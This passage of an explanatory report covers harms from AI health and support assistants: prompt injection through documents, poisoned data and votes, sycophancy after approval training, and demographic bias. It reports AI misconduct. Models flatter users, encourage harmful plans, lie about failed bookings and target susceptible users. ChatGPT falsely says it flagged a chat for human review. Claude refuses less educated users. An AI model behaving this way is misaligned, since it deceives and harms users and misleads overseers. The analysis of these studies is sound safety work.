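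An attacker with that much control may not need to fool the model. A browser extension that can rewrite the patient's question can often rewrite the answer on her screen too. No improvement to the model would prevent that, so for this kind of attack, the security of the browser and the app matters more than the choice of model.

The more realistic danger comes from documents that an assistant looks up or that a patient uploads. An attacker then only has to publish a web page, or send the patient a file. The hidden text needn't be visible to her, since Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, point out that it can sit in a file's metadata or inside an image. Lee and colleagues mention documents and web searches as possible routes but did not test them. Their 94.4% is therefore best read as the chance of success once hidden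 text has reached the patient's message. To get the risk to a patient, one would have to multiply it by the chance that hidden text gets there in the first place:

P(harmful advice) = P(text reaches the model) × P(model follows it)

If hidden text reached one conversation in 100,000 and succeeded 94.4% of the time, about one conversation in 106,000 would contain harmful advice. The one-in-100,000 figure is hypothetical, and the real rate will differ greatly between an assistant that searches the open web and one that reads only a hospital's own leaflets.

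### Questions that contain a false claim

Patients mishear diagnoses, misread test results and come across invented illnesses online. They then include this false information in sincere questions, so no attacker needs access to any system.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), a team also led from Mount Sinai, wrote 300 short cases for *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. Each case contained one invented detail, such as a disease, symptom or laboratory test that does not exist. They gave the cases to six models and counted an error whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. They then repeated the test with a one-line caution in the prompt that some of the information might be inaccurate.

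Without the caution, models elaborated on the invented detail in about two thirds of cases, often confidently explaining conditions and treatments that don't exist. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, brought no significant improvement. This suggests that the errors were not just due to chance. Models did slightly worse on shorter cases, perhaps because these contained less real information.

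Models are likely to make this kind of error because of how they learn. In most text, a question about a disease is followed by information about it, and very few writers reply that the disease does not exist. A model that predicts plausible text will tend to follow the same pattern unless later training has taught it to check first that the disease exists.

The caution helped, but by very different amounts:

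| Model | Errors without the caution | Errors with the caution | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5, in a later test | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

The reminder cut the average error rate by only a third in the figures that Omar and colleagues published, although Klang said in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* (2025) that it cut errors "nearly in half".

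The GPT-5 figures come from vendors' summaries of *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team. The software company Respan gives the 65%, which it says is worse than GPT-4o's result on the same test. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* gives the 7.67%, which would be 23 errors in 300 cases. If these figures are right, GPT-5 was more easily misled than GPT-4o by default, but the warning helped it much more. It probably already had the information needed to question most of the invented terms but didn't use it until prompted.

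*When Helpfulness Backfires*, a study of requests for medical misinformation, supports that reading. It used drugs from a set of 550 with matching brand and generic names. Since both names refer to the same drug, a request to warn people off one and recommend the other makes no sense, and researchers can test separately whether the model can match the names. Models often complied even when they had the knowledge to recognise the request as flawed. A high score on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence that a model will correct a patient who is wrong.

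The invented-terms test counts all errors alike, although not all of them are dangerous. If a patient asks about an imaginary vitamin deficiency and the assistant suggests a balanced diet, no serious harm follows. The danger is greater when the invented term leads the assistant to suggest a drug, or when it draws attention away from a real symptom in the same message.

Telling a model to expect mistakes might also lead it to cast doubt on a correct diagnosis if the disease is so rare that it hardly appears in the model's training data. To measure this, testers would need to add cases in which an unfamiliar term is genuine.

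Reminders seem to help against bad instructions too. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, describes a larger experiment, led by Mount Sinai, that gave 20 open models clinical instructions that conflicted with patient safety. Short reminders to verify or escalate such requests reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. When the researchers repeated the same case ten times, about one in five sets of ten answers was inconsistent, and some of those sets included both safe and harmful choices. A hospital that tries each question only once could easily miss the harmful answer. The cases were multiple-choice, so the rates don't carry over to open conversation, where a model can also ask a question or express doubt.

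### Who could notice

The routes differ in how much access they demand and in who is in a position to discover the problem.

| Where the bad material enters | What an attacker needs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Text on pages that a developer collects | The developer, by screening data or testing the planted subject |
| Fine-tuning data | A way to add examples, perhaps through a contractor | Whoever prepares the data, by checking examples and their origin |
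| A patient's message on its way to the model | Control of an extension, a plug-in or connecting software | Someone who compares the message as typed with the message as received |
| A document that the assistant reads | The ability to publish, edit or send the document | The operator, if it keeps a record of what the assistant read |
| The patient's own question | Nothing, or a way to mislead the patient beforehand | Anyone who looks up the claim |

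Poisoned pretraining data could affect the most people, because many health services may build their assistants on the same model. It is also the hardest problem for those services to investigate. A hospital that rents a model usually can't inspect the training data, and a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. Planted misinformation is somewhat easier to find, since testers can ask about subjects that someone might want to distort, such as vaccines, though they can miss subjects they don't think to test.

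An altered message can be hard to notice because the patient sees only the question she typed, while the operator sees only the one that arrived. If the altered version includes a strange guideline, the operator may assume that the patient pasted it in. An app could send a digital fingerprint of the original message for comparison, but a malicious extension might change the text before the app computes the fingerprint.

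The knowledge-graph screen checks the assistant's answer, so it could in principle catch a recommendation of thalidomide for a pregnant woman whether the cause was poisoned training data, hidden instructions or a mistaken question. But Alber and colleagues tested it only on the output of poisoned models, and it can't flag medically acceptable advice that an advertiser paid for.

False claims in a patient's own question are the easiest to check, since a doctor can read the whole exchange. The patient is unlikely to know enough to check them herself, but an assistant could search a trusted medical source before it answers. Mount Sinai's researchers planned to test such retrieval tools next. Searching the open web would be less reliable, because someone may have published a page about the invented disease.

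## What happens when an assistant learns from its users' approval?

An assistant trained on people's ratings can give bad advice just because earlier users liked that kind of advice, even if nobody planted any text. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

### From a rating to a reward

The usual method has three steps, according to the survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024). Developers first fine-tune a model on sample answers. They then collect people's choices between two answers to the same question and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the last step, called reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The raters may be paid workers or ordinary users.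 Users mostly give a single answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, and some training methods use those votes without a reward model.

Reward models commonly assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two answers' scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In an invented example, a man tells an emotional-support assistant that his sister hasn't replied for two days and that he wants to write to her and break off contact. One hundred people in his position compare two answers.

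| Answer | People who prefer it at once | People it would have helped more, a month later |
|---|---|---|
| A: agrees that he should send the message | 60 | 25 |
| B: sympathises, but suggests waiting a day | 40 | 75 |

The reward model learns only from the middle column. To predict a 60% preference for A, it has to score A higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

Training then magnifies the difference. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from its original behaviour. With the standard penalty, the ideal result multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where a small β means a weak penalty. If the assistant originally gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The assistant would give answer A about 98% of the time, although 40 of the 100 raters preferred B. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly,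 but it moves towards whichever answer scores higher, even when the vote was close.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed.

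OpenAI trains on several reward signals, which measure, for example, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined changes to how feedback was used, to memory and to how fresh the data was. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

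A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − w) × main score + w × approval score

and an honest answer beats a flattering one by 0.3 on the main score but loses by 0.5 on approval. The honest answer wins as long as w, the weight on approval, is below 0.375. Two changes that each raise w from zero to 0.2 would do no damage separately, but together they would make the flattering answer win. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

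Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Several checks before the release had failed to stop it. The model did well in standard tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and released the update largely because of their response.

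That trial was a poor check for this fault because it measured votes, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on those measures.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over behaviour problems even if users liked the model in trials. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

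The votes probably contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell from either account how much, because the company changed several things at once and did not report how the model would have behaved without the new signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

Personalisation, one of the promised remedies, may itself increase sycophancy. OpenAI wanted to offer users more of it, but noted that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on claims and requests that invited undue agreement. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A previous conversation with a different person also raised it,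 while a long neutral text lowered it slightly.

### Allan Brooks's conversation

Restoring the old version of GPT-4o did not end the problem. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Brooks gave up these beliefs after about three weeks of paranoia, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

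Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025) writes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report its own behaviour, it repeatedly assured him that it had marked the conversation for urgent human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name that ChatGPT called him. A later one encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down, which is far too crude a signal to convey what he was trying to report.

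Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT to detect this kind of behaviour. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was special. Adler argues that OpenAI could have noticed the danger if it had used its own tools.

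That may be right, but the percentages are hard to interpret without the same measurements for ordinary conversations. If the classifiers also flagged half the messages in a friendly chat about cooking, they would be of limited use as an alarm. Brooks's case became known because it went badly, so it can't show how common such conversations are. The transcript also doesn't show whether training on approval caused ChatGPT to agree with him. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress, partly by encouraging breaks in long sessions.

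### A model that learned whom to mislead

An experiment can test the cause more directly by training a model on approval and comparing its behaviour before and after. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that is now several generations old. Other language models played the users and gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

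In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. In another setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip.

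A model predictably learns to please users who all reward harmful answers. More worryingly, when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible.

Invented approval rates show why training favours this behaviour:

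| What the model does | Approval among 98% of users | Approval among the susceptible 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful plans | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Misleading the minority raises average approval by only 1.2 percentage points. Training can still optimize for a gain that small, but an operator who watches the average would hardly notice it.

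Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the harmful behaviour either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Williams and colleagues then mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the benchmark scores. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but led it to discourage users from travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

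These results came from conversations of one or two turns, in situations the researchers chose because they expected trouble. Larger models of up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. But no real people took part, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs in practice.

### What later studies found about the cause

Feedback from real users gives some support to the concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on conversations with Claude, and found that users tended to rate conversations favourably when they contained exchanges that could undermine the user's own judgement or control. However, each vote covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

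Other studies suggest that approval only partly explains sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after fine-tuning on sample answers, before any preference training, as they were when finished. In one model, the score on a test of flattering personal advice rose from 41% to 77% during fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

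A developer who stopped using votes would therefore still have to check the sample answers. OpenAI says people or existing models write them, so an older model could pass its sycophancy on to a new one. But Yang and colleagues studied published sets of preferences rather than a live stream of users' votes, so their results don't rule out that votes had a large effect in the GPT-4o update.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, and how often the less agreeable one, in three public datasets of ratings. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often in all three, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, people in the Anthropic data chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, close to the 60–40 split in the example of the sister.

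Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right. The datasets differed most on unsound moral claims. On these, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who come to compare models, whereas Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. An operator can therefore change what an assistant learns from approval by changing who gives feedback and what they are asked.

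Replacing people with an LLM judge doesn't automatically solve the problem. The same researchers trained a small model with judges that rewarded qualities such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judges downplayed those qualities. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce it. Qualities chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

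### What sycophantic advice does to people

An assistant that agrees too much is a serious problem only if people act on what it tells them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that did not automatically take their side. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the other experiment, where participants read about an invented conflict.

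*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a study with 1,500 participants and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Its advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the advice to drive them apart.

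Participants apparently learned something from the advice despite its bias. When the experimenters made the chatbot even more sycophantic, people's choices converged less but ended up no further apart than those of people without a chatbot.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with more balanced advice and found the balanced advice better. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared typical AI advice with no advice and found the typical advice useful on average. Someone in a quarrel with a friend may still be worse off than the average investor in an experiment, because the assistant gets only one side. An average over 1,500 people is also very weak evidence about someone like Brooks.

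The studies also seem to disagree about what users want. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic model, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. But Cheng and colleagues' model agreed with users about as much as commercial models do, and Conlon and Schwardmann's agreed far more. Users may like roughly the amount of agreement they already get. If so, learning from approval would make a blunt model more flattering but would not make every model increasingly so.

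### Votes meant to change the model

The people in these studies gave their honest opinions, but other users may vote to change what the model tells everyone. Microsoft's Tay learned from hostile users in real time in 2016, whereas developers who collect votes and retrain later can inspect the data first.

That delay doesn't protect the model if the inspection misses the false votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could only send messages and vote, like any user. The attacker got the model to produce a false statement some of the time and approved it whenever it appeared. After training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them from the attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

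In a test with false financial news, 100 false examples had a clear effect, even among 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of false examples mattered more than their share of the data, as with the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues planted in training data.

The attack worked much less well on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. When asked what the invented animal was, the model usually gave its original answer. Even when half of the 10,000 examples came from the attacker, the model gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception and appeared in 60% of open answers. A support assistant mostly answers open questions, so the multiple-choice figures probably overstate the danger to its users. The experiments also used small open models without the filters a company might apply, such as a limit on how many votes from one account enter the training data.

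People can manipulate a ranking even when every vote is honest. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studied public rankings in which people compare two models' answers. A manipulator can ask questions only in a language where a favoured model does especially well, and then vote honestly. Filters for false votes would not catch this, and the ranking would overstate the model's general quality. If developers later reuse the same questions to test new models, those tests will also favour similar models.

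### Why operators still need feedback

Without feedback, an operator would miss many failures that its own tests don't cover. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users' reactions in the first two days helped it recognise the fault in the GPT-4o update. In one example on OpenAI's alignment blog, a user grew frustrated after waiting hours for work that the assistant had promised but not delivered. In another, the assistant warned a user against asking someone for money, then wrote a polished request for a gift card that could have been used in a romance scam. A model had flagged that conversation because the messages seemed to show emotional distress, so an imperfect signal still helped reveal a real failure.

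Using feedback to find conversations to investigate is safer than using it as a direct reward. After a complaint about a missing booking, an operator can check the booking system's records, which don't depend on how confident the assistant sounds. Reviewers also need to read some highly rated conversations, because the users whom Williams and colleagues' model misled were the ones who gave it a thumbs-up.

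## Who gets worse help because the data are skewed?

Like average approval, average accuracy can hide harm to a small group of users. If an assistant is right 90% of the time for 95 users in 100 and 60% of the time for the other five, its overall accuracy is still 88.5%.

### Where unequal help comes from

Sometimes the training text contains little about a group of people, or little in their language. Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, asked a model whether testosterone would make a transgender man infertile. It suggested freezing his sperm, although transgender men don't produce sperm. A shortage of training text can affect larger groups too. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, point out that outdated medical guidance is more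 common in training data than the newest guidance, so patients whose recommended treatment has just changed may get old advice.

In other cases, the text covers a group thoroughly but records prejudice or past neglect. Doctors in the United States have long given minority patients less pain treatment than white patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which half of a sample of white medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Participants who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower. A model that learns from such doctors' records could recommend less pain relief for Black patients, and adding more such records would reinforce the pattern.

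The people who rate a model's answers during training may also differ from the people it serves. A rater with a good family doctor may not notice that an answer is useless to someone without one. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) suggest in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that raters who know little about a subject favour answers that confirm what they already believe. Training could then teach a model to give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated. This is a hypothesis, since the researchers tested finished models and did not examine their training.

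### When a difference is justified

Two people who ask the same question sometimes need different answers. A transgender man worried about his fertility may need advice about freezing eggs, while a cisgender man needs advice about sperm. Chang and colleagues therefore sorted their test cases by whether the patient's identity mattered to the care. Lesbian women need cervical screening on the same schedule as other women, so a model should not advise them differently. But for a man who has unprotected sex with both men and women, the sex of his partners affects which preventive drugs a doctor should consider, and none of the four models mentioned the relevant antibiotic.

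Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who's Asking?* that an assistant may adapt its wording and complexity to the user but should keep the facts the same. Models often change the facts too. For *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2026), graders compared answers to pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity and judged that 91% of the pairs should have received the same answer, yet most of the answers differed in content.

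### The counterfactual test

Researchers look for unjustified differences with a counterfactual test. They keep the question fixed, change only who is asking or whom it concerns, and compare the answers. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026) points out that researchers can give a model the same case with a male and a female patient, whereas nobody can observe one real patient as both. The test can't show why the model's answer changed.

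In an invented example, researchers send an assistant 1,000 messages about chest pain, each in two versions that differ only in whether the sender claims to be an accountant or a cleaner. In 60 cases, the assistant tells the accountant to see a doctor and the cleaner to rest at home. In 20 cases, it does the reverse.

flip rate = (60 + 20) / 1,000 = 8%

net shift = (60 − 20) / 1,000 = 4 percentage points towards resting at home

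The flip rate alone is weak evidence of bias, because models also change their answers after trivial edits. Suppose the researchers reword the accountants' messages without changing their meaning, and 76 answers change, 38 in each direction. The flip rate is 7.6%, almost the same as before, but the net shift is zero. If the cleaners' 80 changes had been equally likely to go in either direction, a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments, so the direction of the changes indicates bias here.

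Real results can look much like the rewording in this example. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Young and Matthews cite a study of clinical agents built on six models, in which even repeating the same prompt changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of the decisions, depending on the model.

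### Users who describe themselves

Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. They put a short biography of an invented user before each question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. Newer models have since replaced all three, although the team presented the work at a conference as recently as January 2026.

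All three models answered the questions about misconceptions significantly less accurately for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they received no biography. Results on the science questions were more mixed, and GPT-4's small drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who had both little education and limited English.

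Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when given no user biography. The other two models did not refuse these users more often. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, some of which imitated broken English. In a politer refusal, Claude told a villager that it "would not want to guess and possibly mislead you", even though it answered the same question correctly for others. An attempt to protect people from misinformation may have led Claude to withhold information from those who seemed least educated.

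Akpinar and colleagues tested a wider range of self-descriptions with six models and five sets of factual questions. Some of the invented users had an obvious interest in the question, while others had an unrelated job or hobby. The effect was largest on questions about biomedical research that have a yes, no or maybe answer:

| Model | Correct with no description | Correct for a user with a related interest | Correct for an unrelated user |
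|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0% | 46.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

Claude 3 Sonnet lost more than half of its correct answers when the user's background did not fit the question. Many of the lost answers were refusals rather than false statements. Among 2,000 cases where an unrelated description changed whether the answer was correct, the most common problem was a claimed lack of knowledge (868 cases). One model refused to tell a Colombian swimmer who invented the hovercraft because the question had nothing to do with swimming.

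The descriptions covered jobs, interests, reading levels and credulity, so the study does not measure racial or gender bias. But it shows how a model can treat people unequally without any hostile stereotype, by guessing too narrowly what a person might want to know. For example, a cleaner asking about a clinical trial could get less help than a nurse asking the same question.

### Identity labels in medical cases

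The largest study of labels in medical cases appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, by the Mount Sinai team that also tested models with invented diseases. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. They compared the results with doctors' judgements and with unlabelled versions of the cases, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025).

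Models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for people with high incomes. The 2026 review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences. A higher income does not make a scan more useful, though homelessness can be a good reason to keep someone in hospital, since it is harder to recover on the street.

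The models recommended mental health assessments too often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, but the sources disagree about the comparison. Chang and colleagues describe the rate as six to seven times what was clinically appropriate, while the 2026 review describes it as six to seven times the rate for other groups. Random changes in answers could hardly produce such a large difference in one direction, so this is much stronger evidence of bias than a flip rate. The bias also led to more care, which can itself be harmful. For example, a patient with a broken wrist who has to see a psychiatrist first may reasonably conclude that the hospital considers her identity an illness.

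Chang and colleagues gave 38 prompts, 21 of which mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, to the May 2024 versions of four models, which newer ones have since replaced. Medically trained reviewers checked each answer for safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. Depending on the model, they judged 43–62% of answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned such an identity, and 47–65% when it did not.

Those ranges provide no evidence that mentioning an identity made an answer more likely to be inappropriate. With only 21 and 17 prompts, one answer changes a model's rate by five or six percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate gap. The kinds of fault did differ. For a gay man with a runny nose and a cough, Claude 3 Haiku cited his history of male partners as one reason to consider COVID-19 and raised the possibility of sexually transmitted infections. It also refused three of the prompts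 that mentioned an identity and none of the others. But models also drew strange conclusions from harmless details. GPT-4o recommended a heart test for a healthy student athlete partly because he was interested in cardiology.

### Typos and informal wording

The way people write also reveals something about them. For *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered about 200 health questions, most of them from a Reddit forum, and sent them to GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model, all now old. They added typos and extra spaces to imitate people with limited English or little computer experience, and made some messages sound more anxious or dramatic. The models' answers had to include, among other things, a judgment on whether the patient could manage at home.

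Because models vary anyway, the researchers subtracted the changes they got by repeating the original message.

| Alteration | Additional changes in advice about managing at home | Additional changes towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 points | 1.0 point (not significant) |
| All lower case | 6.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Dramatic or informal wording | 12.9 points | 6.5 points |
| Average of nine alterations | 7.3 points | 4.6 points |

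Typos therefore made this advice less stable, but there is only weak evidence that they made models more likely to advise people to stay at home. Informal language had a clearer effect. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but the study's 7% is the rate at which advice changed in either direction, and the increase in self-management advice was about 5%. In a separate test with 1,333 cases, typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points, both in conversations and when the model received the whole case at once.

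The team's follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), found that models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did when a patient's gender or writing style changed. Yang, Levy and colleagues reanalysed that dataset and compared each alteration with a paraphrase that changed a similar amount of text. Only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. Their method can detect bias, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

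The reanalysis makes it doubtful that those models responded to gender or style in particular. Patients still have a problem, though, if any rewording of a question can change whether the assistant sends them to a doctor. This fragility affects everyone, but it harms some people more if their wording leads to worse answers more often.

*Lost in Translation* (2026) suggests that people who write less fluent English get worse help with writing tasks. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens started from 174,000 real users' requests for writing help, produced 190,911 variants with different features of non-native English, and tested 34 models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but they did imitate a prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality, and the least fluent prompts received substantially worse answers than the most fluent. Someone who asks for help with a job application because her English is weak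 may therefore get a weaker letter. The study covered only writing tasks, so the result may not apply to medical advice.

### Tests of newer models

Young and Matthews tested 17 models on pain treatment, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians, and varied the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons in this larger experiment showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale.

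The opioid results were less precise. An earlier experiment in the same study, with four models, could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. It could therefore have missed a gap as large as the one in a group of emergency patients that Young and Matthews cite, where 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid despite similar pain scores. Differences between models were far larger than any between patients. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model. Some of that range may come from differences in software and prompt format.

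*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) reports more changes. For each model, it made 7,050 comparisons between assessments of dental X-rays with and without demographic information about the patient.

| What changed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.2% | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| Treatment plan | 4.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
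| Pain management | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Stated confidence | 5.0% | 45.6% | 9.7% |

We cannot tell from these flip rates which patients, if any, were worse off. The changes in diagnosis also fall within the range that other models produced when given the same clinical prompt twice. Pain management hardly changed, which fits Young and Matthews' result. Neither study covers the newest models or repeats the mental health question on which the Mount Sinai team found the largest bias. Newer models may well treat pain patients more equally than doctors have, but it would be rash to assume the same of psychiatric referrals.

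### Do invented identities resemble real users?

Real people rarely begin a question about science with a paragraph about their village and their poor English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their generated biographies contained stereotypes that may have exaggerated the results. Chang and colleagues similarly criticize medical studies that put a label such as "lesbian" in the first line of every case, because doctors usually mention such a label there only if it is relevant.

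An unrealistic label can also hide bias. Models have learned to be careful about race, and an explicit label may trigger that caution when a name would not. Young and Matthews tested this by replacing the labels with names that suggested a race and sex. They expected the names to reveal a disparity but found none. However, they used only two names per group, and they cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias.

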